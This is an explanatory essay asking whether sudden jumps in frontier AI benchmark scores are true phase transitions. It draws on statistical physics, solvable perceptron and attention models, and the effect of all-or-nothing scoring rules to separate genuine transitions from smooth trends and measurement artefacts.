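# Are sharp jumps in frontier AI performance phase transitions? How to tell a transition in generalisation from a gradual trend

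## What a jump in scores is and what could explain it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google release new ones every few months, and sometimes a new model solves tasks at which its predecessor almost always failed. Some researchers liken these jumps to phase transitions, which are abrupt physical changes such as the freezing of water. The comparison implies that the way a model handles unfamiliar problems changed suddenly rather than gradually. Test scores alone cannot establish this, because several ordinary processes would produce the same scores.

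Reports of such jumps are common. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it reported testers' remarks that tasks "near-impossible" for Claude Sonnet 4.5 a few weeks earlier were now within reach. The programmer Willison (2026) agrees in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, and counts two more such moments in the following year: the arrival of models that could keep working until they reached a goal if they had the right tools, and a sudden competence at 3D modelling and game design. Willison was still undecided about whether Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, was another turning point or just one more improvement.

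### How companies train and test a model

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers set these numbers in two main stages.

Training begins with pretraining, which Greene (2026) describes in *Compression and Intelligence*. The developer starts with random parameters and runs the model over a very large body of text. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The loss measures how poorly the model predicted the token that came next, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to lower it.

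The same number, computed on text that the developer kept out of training, serves as a measure of progress. This is the pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, and lower is better. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words, look up the probability *p* that it assigned to "chocolate", and take the negative natural logarithm of *p*. Then do the same for every token in the text and average the results:

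loss = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(tokenₜ | all earlier tokens)

Here T is the number of tokens. A probability of 0.5 for the right token adds 0.69 to the sum, a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11, and a probability of 1 adds nothing. The loss changes whenever these probabilities change, so it reflects improvements far too small to turn a wrong answer into a right one. As Raschka notes, though, it measures prediction, not success at tasks.

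The later stage, post-training, makes the predictor useful. Much of it is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make the successful attempts more likely. This training produces reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. According to Raschka, pretraining supplies the knowledge, post-training gives access to it, and the harness (the software around the model that runs its tools) lets the model apply it. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on the international scientific report of that name, notes that developers increasingly seek gains from post-training.

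Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually given in FLOP (floating-point operations). It grows with the number of parameters and the amount of training text.

Researchers test models on benchmarks, which are sets of problems with an agreed scoring rule. The most common score is accuracy, the share of problems that the model gets right. Guessing earns about 25% on a test with four options per question, and close to zero when the model has to write out a number. A model "at chance" scores about the same as guessing, so its accuracy doesn't show how close it is to being able to do the task.

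Which problems a model solves matters as much as how many. A model generalises when it does well on problems absent from its training data, and it memorises when it reproduces answers from that data. A pupil who has only memorised the multiplication tables can answer 7 × 8 but needs to know the method to answer 17 × 38. Scores distinguish generalisation from memorisation only if the tester knows what was in the training data, which for a frontier model includes much of the public internet. In protein folding, for example, frontier models had recently begun to predict shapes well enough for people to talk of replacing specialised systems. Ouyang, in *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning*, tested a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos with controls for memorisation and reached the conclusion in the title. A score that only counts correct shapes can't distinguish recall from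 reasoning. Evidence of a phase transition in *generalisation* therefore has to come from problems that the model could not have memorised.

### Three kinds of jump

People use "jump" for at least three different comparisons, and arguments about phase transitions slide easily from one to another.

A release jump is a difference in scores between successive models. Users notice this kind of jump, but it is hard to interpret because a developer changes the compute, the data, the post-training and often the harness between releases. Even the step from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5 probably mixes a change of date with a change of size, since Opus is Anthropic's name for a larger class of model than Sonnet. The cause can also differ from one year to the next, as it may well have done for OpenAI's models between 2025 and 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026),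 disclosed the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart but have similar losses, from which the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, infers that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from post-training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, published by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) estimate that the loss has fallen roughly seven times faster since about February 2026 than it did before.

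A size jump is a jump in scores between small and large models that one developer built at about the same time, keeping everything except scale as constant as possible. The standard example is three-digit addition in GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in several sizes in 2020. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reports accuracy of about 1% with 6 billion parameters, 8% with 13 billion and 80% with 175 billion. The last two models differ in size by a factor of thirteen, so we can't tell from three points whether accuracy jumped somewhere in that gap or rose steadily across it.

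Checkpoint jumps happen inside a single training run. Developers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and anyone who has them can test them in order. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the best-known case, which Olsson and colleagues found in a study of 34 small and mid-sized models. The jump was in in-context learning, the use of earlier text in a prompt to predict later text better. The gain from it was less than 0.15 nats (the unit of the loss above) until the models had processed between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and then rose abruptly to about 0.4. Such changes can reverse. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026), Wen, Wu and colleagues report that throughout pretraining, models switched suddenly and often between copying memorised patterns and generalising on a suite of simple tests.

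A jump of one kind does not imply a jump of another. In the study by Olsson and colleagues, every model with more than one layer went through the change and ended at roughly the same level. A researcher who compared only the finished models, leaving out the one-layer ones, would have drawn a nearly flat line across sizes, even though each training run contained a jump. Scores can also jump across sizes when every run improves evenly from start to finish, if the large models get much further than the small ones. Companies mostly publish scores for finished models only, so the public usually sees one point per training run and cannot tell from a release jump whether anything abrupt happened during training.

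### How the comparison with physics entered the field

The comparison to phase transitions took hold in 2022, starting with jumps in scores that appear as models get larger. That year a collaboration of 450 researchers published BIG-bench, the Beyond the Imitation Game benchmark, with 204 tasks for language models. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* recounts that performance on most tasks improved smoothly with model size, but on some it stayed near zero for a while and then rose sharply. The collaboration called this "breakthrough" behaviour, and other researchers compared it to water turning into ice.

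In June of the same year, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gave the pattern the name still used for it, emergence, in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They took the idea from "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson. Emergence in this sense is when a quantitative change in a system produces a qualitative change in its behaviour. They called a language model's ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models", and added that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. On a graph of performance against scale, performance stays near chance up to some threshold and then rises well above chance. They wrote that this qualitative change is also known as a phase transition.

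Their evidence was a collection of such graphs, and they catalogued 137 abilities. On the arithmetic tasks of BIG-bench, GPT-3's scores rose from near zero at about 2 × 10²² FLOP of training compute (13 billion parameters) and those of Google's LaMDA at about 10²³ (68 billion). On a test called Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing. GPT-3's developers had suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later did better than guessing without the redesign they had proposed.

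These thresholds mark where scores first rise above chance, which is far below mastery. Wei and colleagues list three-digit addition as emerging in GPT-3 at 13 billion parameters, but Berti and colleagues put its accuracy at that size at only 8%. The thresholds also vary between model families. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters scored above chance, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. The PaLM model was newer and had used less compute, so its ability on those tasks came from changes in how it was built or trained, perhaps better data, rather than from greater scale.

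The definition also combines abruptness and surprise, although either can occur without the other. Water freezes abruptly, but at a predictable temperature. A smooth curve can surprise everyone who didn't measure its early part. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) similarly objects that the definition concerns only the shape of a graph and ignores the mechanism inside the model. If developers had only ever built large models, nobody would have seen small ones fail, and the same abilities would not have counted as emergent.

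Wei and colleagues' definition of an emergent ability does not require the rise to have any particular steepness, and it includes no test of whether the rise would sharpen in larger systems, which a physicist would want to know. *Emergence* (2025), a survey of the concept across the sciences, is therefore too generous in crediting them with making talk of phase transitions "concrete and rigorous". Both "breakthrough" and "emergent ability" are better treated as names for a pattern that researchers saw in 2022 and then had to explain.

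### Four explanations

A jump in scores could be a measurement artefact, produced by the scoring rule, the test items or the test set-up without a comparable change in the model. A bathroom scale that shows only whole tens of kilograms can show a sudden gain of ten when its owner has gained a few grams. The possibility of an artefact was the earliest serious objection to emergent abilities. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a recent overview of the field, summarises the objection as the claim that all-or-nothing metrics create the jumps.

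The model may also have improved as much as the scores suggest, but along a smooth trend that observers caught at its steepest point. Days lengthen fastest around the spring equinox, so someone who looks outside at six o'clock at the start and end of March sees a marked change, though each day differed little from the one before. Many abilities could follow such a curve, flat at first, then steep, then flat again near a perfect score. In a note of 4 January, Willison (2026) described the previous November's models in much the same way, as incremental gains that had tipped "across an invisible capability line" and opened up many harder coding problems.

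A change of pace is different because the trend itself breaks. A new input can explain the break, just as fitting an electric motor explains why a cyclist covers more ground each day. In AI, the new input may be a larger training run, better data or a new method. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, sees such a break with the arrival of reasoning models in September 2024. On three of the four measures it examined, reasoning models show a one-off step up followed by a trend two to three times as steep. On its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single number per model, Epoch AI fits a straight line of 14 points a year to the best scores since then, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training.

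The last candidate is a phase transition, in which a small change in one condition switches the whole system to a different kind of behaviour. Water cooled one degree at a time stays liquid until it reaches 0°C, then freezes, even though nothing new has been added and the last degree of cooling is no larger than the others. For a language model, the condition might be the amount of training data or the number of parameters, and the change might be from relying on memorised cases to solving unseen problems by a general method.

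More than one of these explanations can hold at once. Suppose that a developer adopts a better method of reinforcement learning, which doubles the pace of improvement. The next model then improves more in six months than its predecessor did, and crosses the steep part of the curve for some task, on a benchmark that gives no credit for partly correct work. A change of pace, a smooth trend and an artefact have all contributed to the jump that users see, and the useful question is how much each contributed. Phase transitions can also occur without a jump in the score. If a model acquires thousands of small skills, each abruptly but at different moments, a score that averages over them will rise smoothly.

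## What would have to be true for it to be a phase transition

Physicists call a change in a system's collective behaviour a phase transition only if it is abrupt in a strict sense, and a steep curve on a graph may not meet that standard. Anyone who applies the term to a language model needs to say what corresponds to each part of the definition.

### The physicists' terms

The condition that varies is the control parameter. For water in a pan it is usually the temperature. The quantity whose behaviour changes is the order parameter, and every transition has its own, as Kadanoff explains in *More is the Same* (2009). When water boils, the order parameter is the density. In a magnet it is the magnetisation, which measures how far the atoms' spins line up. (A spin is in effect a tiny magnet, and in the simplest models it can point only up or down.)

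In a first-order transition, the order parameter jumps. Water at 100°C and normal pressure turns into steam about 1,600 times less dense, with no stable density in between. In a continuous transition, the order parameter grows from zero without a jump, but its graph has a corner where the growth begins. Iron becomes magnetic in this way as it cools through about 770°C.

A system near a first-order transition can also get stuck. Very pure water stays liquid well below 0°C until a disturbance starts the freezing. Physicists call such a state metastable, meaning that it survives small disturbances although another state is more stable. Lecture notes by the physicist Grover describe this in a material with an ordered and a disordered phase. The ordered phase persists above the transition temperature during heating, and the disordered phase persists below it during cooling. The change therefore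 happens at a higher temperature during heating than during cooling, an effect known as hysteresis.

A system can move between two plainly different kinds of behaviour without a phase transition. Kadanoff's diagram for water shows such a path from liquid to vapour. Liquid water that is compressed beyond about 22 megapascals, heated and then decompressed becomes vapour without boiling. Kadanoff also infers that a transition separates water from ice, because people can walk on ice but not on water. That conclusion is right, but the difference in behaviour isn't enough to prove it. For the same reason, one AI model failing a task and another solving it is weak evidence of a phase transition between them.

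### A magnet worked through

The standard example is a magnet in which each spin tends to line up with its neighbours while heat disturbs the alignment. An approximation called mean-field theory replaces the actual neighbours of a spin by the average over the whole magnet. With no outside magnetic field, the magnetisation m then has to satisfy

m = tanh(Km)

Here K is the critical temperature divided by the actual temperature, so K rises as the magnet cools. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1 and has a slope of 1 at zero. The equation describes feedback. If the spins have average alignment m, their combined influence gives each spin an average alignment of tanh(Km), which must equal m.

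Suppose that chance gives the magnet a slight alignment of 0.1. At K = 0.9, putting 0.1 into the right-hand side gives 0.090, putting that in gives 0.081, and the alignment shrinks towards zero. At K = 1.1 the same steps give 0.110, then 0.120, and the alignment grows until it settles at about 0.50. The change from shrinking to growing happens at exactly K = 1, and for every K up to 1 the only solution is m = 0. Above that, the positive solution is about 0.17 at K = 1.01 and about 0.66 at K = 1.2. Just above the threshold, m is close to √(3(K − 1)), so the graph of m against K rises vertically from zero and then flattens.

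This is a continuous transition, but someone who measured only at K = 0.9 and K = 1.1 would see m go from 0 to 0.50 and might well report a jump. Only closely spaced measurements would show that m passes through every value in between.

The same magnet has a first-order transition if the temperature stays fixed and the control parameter is an outside field h. The equation becomes m = tanh(Km + h). At K = 1.2, the stable value of m is +0.66 under the faintest upward field and −0.66 under the faintest downward one. If the spins start out pointing down and an upward field is slowly increased, the equation keeps a downward solution, now metastable, until h reaches about 0.056, where m jumps from −0.41 to +0.73. If the field is then lowered and reversed, the spins stay up until h falls to about −0.056. Between those two values of h, the magnet's state depends on its history.

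### Why size matters

Strictly speaking, no finite object has a phase transition. Kadanoff argues this from the probability of each arrangement of spins, which is an exponential function of the arrangement's energy divided by the temperature. All the measurable averages come from sums of these exponentials. A finite sum of smooth positive terms is smooth, so the averages can have jumps or corners only if the sum is infinite.

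In a finite magnet, the jump is rounded instead. If N spins are cold enough to flip together as one block with alignment m₀, their average, given enough time at each field h, is roughly m₀ tanh(N m₀ h). Most of the change from down to up happens while h is within 1/(N m₀) of zero. For m₀ = 0.66, that distance is 0.015 for 100 spins and 0.00015 for 10,000. A visible piece of iron has more than 10²⁰ atoms, so no instrument could resolve the rounding, and physicists can treat the transition as sharp.

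By contrast, a million spins that have no effect on one another have an average of tanh(h), the same curve as a single spin. Adding more spins reduces the noise but doesn't make the curve steeper. This is a crossover, a change that may be fast but stays equally smooth however large the system is. A curve measured at only one system size can't be used to distinguish a crossover from a rounded transition. That requires repeating the measurement at several sizes and checking whether the change sharpens as theory predicts, a method called finite-size scaling.

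Even an infinitely large system may have no phase transition. The physicist Ernst Ising found none in an infinitely long line of spins, because heat always disrupts the alignment somewhere, and the spins on one side of the break no longer influence those on the other. Mean-field theory wrongly predicts a transition at K = 1 for this line, and even for a magnet with a handful of spins, which Kadanoff calls a grave failure of the theory. A formula with a built-in threshold can therefore fit data well even when the system has no threshold.

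### A learning problem with an exact transition

By 1990 physicists were applying these methods to learning, using networks simple enough to solve mathematically. The clearest case is the binary perceptron. A perceptron takes N numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and outputs yes if the total is positive and no otherwise. In the binary version every weight is +1 or −1. One perceptron, the teacher, uses hidden weights to label a set of random examples. The weights of a second perceptron, the student, must then be chosen so that it reproduces all the labels.

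The order parameter is the student's error on unseen examples, meaning the probability that student and teacher disagree about a new one. If they differ in d of their N weights and the examples point equally often in all directions, the error is

ε = (1/π) arccos(1 − 2d/N)

which is zero for a perfect copy and 0.5, the same as guessing, when half the weights are wrong. The control parameter is α, the number of examples per weight, and the system size is N. Haussler, Kearns and colleagues, in *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*, explain why α has to be a ratio. If N grows while the number of examples stays fixed, the student has ever more to learn from the same evidence, and no interesting limit exists. The number of examples and the number of weights must grow together.

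In 1990 Géza Györgyi and, separately, Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung, in *Learning from examples in large neural networks*, found that as α increases, the student's error falls for a while and then drops discontinuously to exactly zero. Haussler and colleagues put the critical value at 1.245 examples per weight, and report that exhaustive computer searches of perceptrons with up to 32 weights agree with this picture. The calculation relied on the replica method, a physics technique that lacked a rigorous justification, and proofs came later. *The Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons* proved that 2.0821 examples per weight are enough for zero error, and a counting argument lowered this bound to 1.448. In 2017 Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues, in *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, proved the physicists' formula and used it to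 compute a threshold of about 1.249.

The counting argument set out by Haussler and colleagues also shows why the error drops suddenly rather than gradually. In a perceptron with 100 weights, only 100 possible students differ from the teacher in a single weight. Given 100 examples, each of these students has about one chance in 730 of fitting them all by luck, so on average 0.14 of them do. About 2.5 × 10¹⁷ students differ in 15 weights. Each is wrong on a quarter of new examples and has only about two chances in ten trillion of fitting all 100, but there are so many of these students that about 53,000 do on average. With 150 examples, that average falls to 0.02. Nearly correct students are so rare that once the examples have ruled out the many mediocre ones, only the teacher's own weights remain.

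Even when the data determine the rule, a learning algorithm may not be able to find it. Barbier and colleagues analysed an efficient algorithm that passes estimates back and forth between weights and examples, and it reaches zero error only above about 1.493 examples per weight. They call the range between 1.249 and 1.493 the hard phase. In this range the data determine the rule, but they knew of no efficient way to extract it and tended to think that none exists. The cause is metastability. Sompolinsky and colleagues had already found that perfect generalisation coexists with a poor state in which the student can get trapped, and Barbier and colleagues recount that other early researchers argued that such states persist at least up to 1.628. A jump in a trained system may therefore occur well away from the point at which the data became sufficient, and a better algorithm could move it without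 any new data.

This may not carry over to language models, because their weights can take a practically continuous range of values. In *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples* (1992), Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby showed that for networks with continuous weights and smooth responses, the error eventually falls as a power of the number of examples, and that discontinuous learning is confined to less smooth networks. Barbier and colleagues also found a smooth decline, with no transition, for a perceptron whose weights were either zero or drawn from a bell curve. But continuous weights don't rule out a jump in a network with more layers. In *Discontinuous Generalization in Large Committee Machines* (1993), Schwarze and Hertz studied networks with a large layer of intermediate units and calculated discontinuous drops in error for both binary and continuous weights.

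Whether there is a phase transition also depends on the rule to be learned. Haussler and colleagues consider a student that learns which of N yes-or-no conditions must all hold for the answer to be yes. If the true answer is always yes, the student goes from no generalisation to perfect generalisation at about log₂N examples. If the true answer is always no, the same student, given the same kind of inputs, improves gradually. Asking whether neural networks have phase transitions is therefore too broad, because the same network can have one on one task and not on another.

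Barbier and colleagues also solved a case that is closer to the stories about frontier models, because its error starts at the level of guessing. The perceptron outputs yes only if the total is large, whether positive or negative. With the cut-off set so that both answers are equally common, the best possible error drops straight from guessing to zero at one example per weight. Their efficient algorithm needs 1.566 examples per weight to reach zero error. When they trained an ordinary neural network with two hidden layers on the problem, it learned the rule only approximately, and only from a considerably larger training set.

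### From word position to word meaning

Perceptrons lack attention layers, the component that distinguishes today's language models. An attention layer updates each token's representation by mixing in information from other tokens, in amounts that can depend on the tokens' positions or on their meanings. In *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model*, Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024) worked out mathematically when a single attention layer uses position and when it uses meaning.

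Their "sentences" have two tokens, each a list of d random numbers. A teacher mixes the tokens partly by a fixed positional rule and partly according to their content, and a student layer learns from n examples of the teacher's output. The control parameter is n/d, the number of examples per dimension, and d is the system size. There are two order parameters: θ, the overlap between the student's weights and the teacher's content-based weights, and m, the overlap between the student's weights and the markers that encode position. (This m has no connection with magnetisation.)

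The training loss has two competing minima. In the positional solution, θ is zero and m is positive, so the student relies on position. In the semantic solution, m is zero and θ is positive, so it relies on content. The positional solution has the lower loss below a critical value of n/d, and the semantic solution has the lower loss above it. At the critical value, error on new examples falls noticeably. The lowest achievable training loss doesn't jump there, because the two solutions have equal loss, so a continuous loss curve is compatible with a first-order transition.

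Cui and colleagues checked the theory on networks of increasing size, with 30 runs at each of ten values of d from 10 to 500. The measured overlaps clustered more tightly around the predicted values as d grew, which is much stronger evidence of a phase transition than a single steep curve.

However, the result concerns the best solution for a given amount of data, not the path that training takes. The experimenters could reach the semantic solution reliably only by starting training from the teacher's own weights, which no real learner would know. From random starting points, training could end at either solution or get stuck elsewhere. The calculation compares separate students that learned from different amounts of data, and its single layer is far simpler than ChatGPT. ScienceBlog's *AI Language Models Learn Like Children, Then Flip a Switch* blurs the distinction between the best solution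 and the path of training when it describes models such as ChatGPT as suddenly switching strategy once they have processed enough text.

### Transitions in the text that a model writes

Some published phase transitions in language models appear when researchers vary the sampling temperature of a trained model, so they don't involve the model learning a new ability. At low temperature, the model nearly always picks the most probable next token, and at higher temperatures it picks improbable ones more often. At the default setting of 1, it uses the probabilities it learned.

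Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima (2024), in *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages*, used a model with 160 million parameters to generate thousands of texts at each temperature. They labelled every word with its part of speech and measured how the correlation between proper nouns at two positions changed with the distance between them. At low temperatures the text became repetitive, and the correlation levelled off above zero as the distance grew. At high temperatures the text became gibberish and the correlation fell quickly towards zero. The boundary between the two was at a temperature of about 1.

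The claim is serious because Nakaishi and colleagues measured how the correlations change with system size. The control parameter is the temperature, and the system size is the length of the text. Below the boundary, the correlation summed over all distances grew in proportion to the length, which implies that it would become infinite in an infinite text, while above the boundary it levelled off. The texts also took longest to settle into their typical statistics near the boundary, an effect called critical slowing down that physicists expect at a continuous transition. The team found similar growth and levelling-off in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and in models of five other languages.

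Even so, the result can't explain a jump in problem-solving, because raising the temperature doesn't teach the model anything. The transition does first appear during training, but around step 100 of 143,000, when most of the model's low-temperature output was still a single repeated token.

Changes with temperature can also be crossovers. *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (2024) reports two changes, near temperatures of 0.02 and 0.5, and concludes that the one at 0.5 is better described as a crossover. That change also appeared in a basic model that picks words by their overall frequency and ignores the words around them. Like the spins that don't affect one another, this model has no collective behaviour that could change.

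Nakaishi and colleagues also argue that natural language is at a critical point, partly because correlations in real text fade with distance as a power law, the slow decline that physicists associate with continuous transitions. But a power law can have other causes. *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages*, a paper from October 2026, describes a counterexample from artificial languages.

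### The difficulty with model size

In each of these cases, the researcher varies one quantity and a separate quantity sets the size of the system, but the usual graph of an emergent ability does not have both.

| System | Control parameter | System size | Order parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet | Temperature or outside field | Number of spins | Magnetisation |
| Binary perceptron | Examples per weight | Number of weights | Error on new examples |
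| Attention layer | Examples per dimension | Dimensions per token | Overlap with content or position weights |
| Generated text | Sampling temperature | Length of text | Correlation between distant words |
| Test score against model size | Number of parameters | Number of parameters | Accuracy |

In the last row, the number of parameters is both the quantity being varied and the size of the system. A physicist would ask whether the rise gets sharper in larger systems, but each point on the graph is a system of a different size, so there is no second curve to compare with the first. The definition can't be applied until someone separates the two roles.

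The magnet shows how misleading such a graph can be. With the temperature fixed below the critical point and a very weak field of h = 0.001, the block formula gives an average magnetisation of about 0.004 for 10 spins, 0.04 for 100, 0.38 for 1,000 and 0.66 for 10,000. On a logarithmic size axis, which graphs of emergent abilities usually use, the curve stays near zero, climbs steeply and levels off, just as it does for an emergent ability. But the formula is smooth in N, and no particular number of spins marks a transition. The magnet does have a transition, but only as the temperature or the field varies. The effect of adding spins is therefore not a phase transition, although "More is different", the slogan that Wei and colleagues borrowed for their paper on emergent abilities, describes it quite well.

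One way to separate the roles is to treat training examples per parameter as the control parameter and the number of parameters as the system size, as in the perceptron. This makes the standard graphs harder to interpret, because a developer who doubles the training data whenever the number of parameters doubles keeps the control parameter constant. If scores jump across models scaled this way, a transition in data per parameter isn't the reason.

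Another option is to let the size of the problem stand for the size of the system. In the always-yes task from Haussler and colleagues, the threshold lies at log₂N examples, where N is the number of conditions the student has to consider. One could similarly test whether the model size needed for a task such as adding numbers grows regularly with the number of digits. One could then test whether accuracy rises more sharply for longer numbers when model size is measured relative to the size needed. This would give a family of curves, one for each number of digits, which a single benchmark score doesn't provide.

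No derivation supports either option for a full-scale language model. Cui and colleagues observe that real models lack a tractable definition of the infinite limit, which theorists need to identify a transition. Experimenters can still check whether the change gets sharper across the available sizes, but they have to propose which quantities should grow and at what rate, and defend that choice.

### What a claimant should be able to show

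Someone who says that a model's ability to generalise went through a phase transition should be able to produce most of the following.

- A control parameter and a separate measure of system size, with data quality, training method and test conditions held constant while each one varies.
- An order parameter measured on problems that the model could not have memorised. It should be fine-grained enough to register small changes, and ideally it should reveal which method the model uses, as the two overlaps do in the attention model.
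- Closely spaced measurements around the threshold. Two points on either side of it can't distinguish a jump from a corner, or either of them from a slope.
- Sharpening with size. The change should occupy a narrower range of the control parameter in larger systems, and its position should settle towards a fixed value. If the width stops shrinking, the change is a crossover.
- For a first-order transition, signs of two competing states. Near the threshold, repeated training runs with different random seeds should end in one state or the other, with few in between, and the outcome should depend on the starting point or on the direction in which the control parameter moves.
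- For a continuous transition, larger differences between repeated runs near the threshold and slower settling there, as in the generated texts.
- A threshold predicted in advance for a size not yet tried. The physicists' formula for the perceptron gave a number that others could check by exhaustive search and, decades later, by proof.

Sharpening with size is the most necessary of these conditions, because the others can be met without a phase transition. Repeated runs can split into two groups because some of them failed, and a smooth trend can pass through a predicted threshold. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, make a looser claim. They trained a 3.6-million-parameter model on Shakespeare, one character at a time, and found that word length, vocabulary and the number of correctly spelled words all shifted together early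 in training. They propose the coherence of words as the order parameter. The shift may well be real, but all the curves come from one model of one size, and a crossover would fit them equally well.

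## Checking whether the scoring rule made the jump

A model can improve steadily and still show a sudden rise in test scores if the scoring rule gives credit only for complete success. This is the easiest of the four explanations to test, because a tester can often rescore the same answers with a different rule.

### Tasks in which every step has to be right

Suppose that a task has L steps and that the model gets each one right with probability p, the per-step success rate. Suppose also that the steps are independent, so that a mistake at one makes a mistake at another neither more nor less likely. The chance of getting two steps right is p × p, the chance of getting three right is p × p × p, and so on. If the task counts only when all L steps are right, then

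score = pᴸ

For a task of 20 steps, this gives:

| Per-step success rate | Average number of mistakes | Chance that all 20 steps are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 82% |

Raising per-step accuracy from 0.80 to 0.90 adds 11 points to the score, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.99 adds 70. The score rises steeply once the average number of mistakes per task falls to about one, even though the model itself doesn't change abruptly.

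Current frontier models show the same effect. *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) had eleven models fill in audit workpapers and marked each workpaper against a list of about ten checks. Kimi K3 met 86.0% of the checks and Claude Opus 5.5 met 95.8%, a difference of about 10 points. When a workpaper passed only if it met every check, the two models scored 28.9% and 69.2%, a difference of about 40 points. With ten independent checks, the formula predicts 22% and 65%. The real scores are a little higher, as we would expect if mistakes tend to cluster in the same workpapers.

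A newer model can even score higher under one way of marking and lower under the other. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra met slightly more checks than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol (91.0% against 89.4%) but passed slightly fewer workpapers (43.6% against 44.2%).

The formula also gives the length of task that a model completes half the time, which is ln 0.5 / ln p steps. This length is 34 steps at a per-step success rate of 0.98, 69 at 0.99 and 138 at 0.995, so halving the error rate roughly doubles it. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this relation to argue that gains that look small at a single step can support exponential growth in task length.

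But independence is only an approximation. The same paper reports that real models don't keep a constant success rate throughout a task, and that they sometimes correct their own mistakes. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant risk of failure per unit of task length described the data on AI agents well, but by 2026 Ord had concluded that the risk probably falls as a task goes on. However, *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk, produces the same apparent decline. Running the same task repeatedly can show whether the risk really falls during the task.

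### Success on every attempt

The same arithmetic applies when a user needs a model to succeed every time. If p is now the chance of completing a whole task, the chance of k successes in a row is pᵏ, which *Beyond pass@1* (2026) calls pass^k. The chance of eight successes in a row is 17% at p = 0.80, 66% at 0.95 and 92% at 0.99. A user who can't tolerate failures may therefore see a model go from useless to dependable while its single-attempt success rate rises by less than 20 percentage points.

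The correct calculation raises each task's success rate to the power k and then averages the results. Applying the formula to a benchmark average gives the wrong answer when tasks differ in difficulty. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 69.2% of the audit workpapers on a single attempt, so the formula would predict that it passes 5% of them (0.692 to the power 8) on all eight attempts. Huang and colleagues found that it passed 44.4%. Its successes were concentrated on the same tasks because some workpapers were easy for it and others nearly impossible.

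Requiring repeated success can also widen the gap between two models. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave models 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of attempts and Kimi K3 on 57.4%, a gap of 9 points. Claude Opus 5 completed 47.5% of the tasks on all 20 attempts and Kimi K3 completed 17.6%, a gap of 30 points.

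A lenient rule can also create a jump, but at low success rates. If one success in k attempts is enough, a model that succeeds on each attempt with probability p scores 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With 20 attempts, a rise in p from 1% to 10% lifts the score from 18% to 88%. The smaller model Qwen3.8-27B solved 89.4% of Li and colleagues' tasks at least once in 20 attempts, 51.7% on a single attempt and 10.9% every time. A report of a jump is hard to interpret unless it states how many attempts the model had and how many had to succeed.

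### The argument that emergent abilities are a mirage

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) turned this arithmetic into a general objection to emergent abilities. They proposed that many of the jumps came from the researcher's choice of scoring rule, and that using too few test questions and comparing too few large models made the problem worse.

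Their mathematical argument starts from scaling laws, the empirical finding that loss falls as a power of model size. Write the loss per token as (N/c)^α, where N is the number of parameters, c is a constant and α is a negative number. Since loss is a negative log-probability, the right token has a probability of exp(−(N/c)^α). If an answer has L tokens and all of them must be right, then

accuracy = exp(−L(N/c)^α)

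On the usual graph, which has a logarithmic axis for model size, this curve stays near zero for small models and then climbs steeply, even though the loss has no threshold. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the tokens are not independent and use the power law only as an illustration.

Multiplying by the answer length L is equivalent to choosing a larger c, so a longer answer moves the curve to the right without making the climb steeper. The climb looks more sudden because more of the small models lie on the flat part of the curve. If answer length is treated as the system size, this is a crossover, because a phase transition would get sharper as answers got longer.

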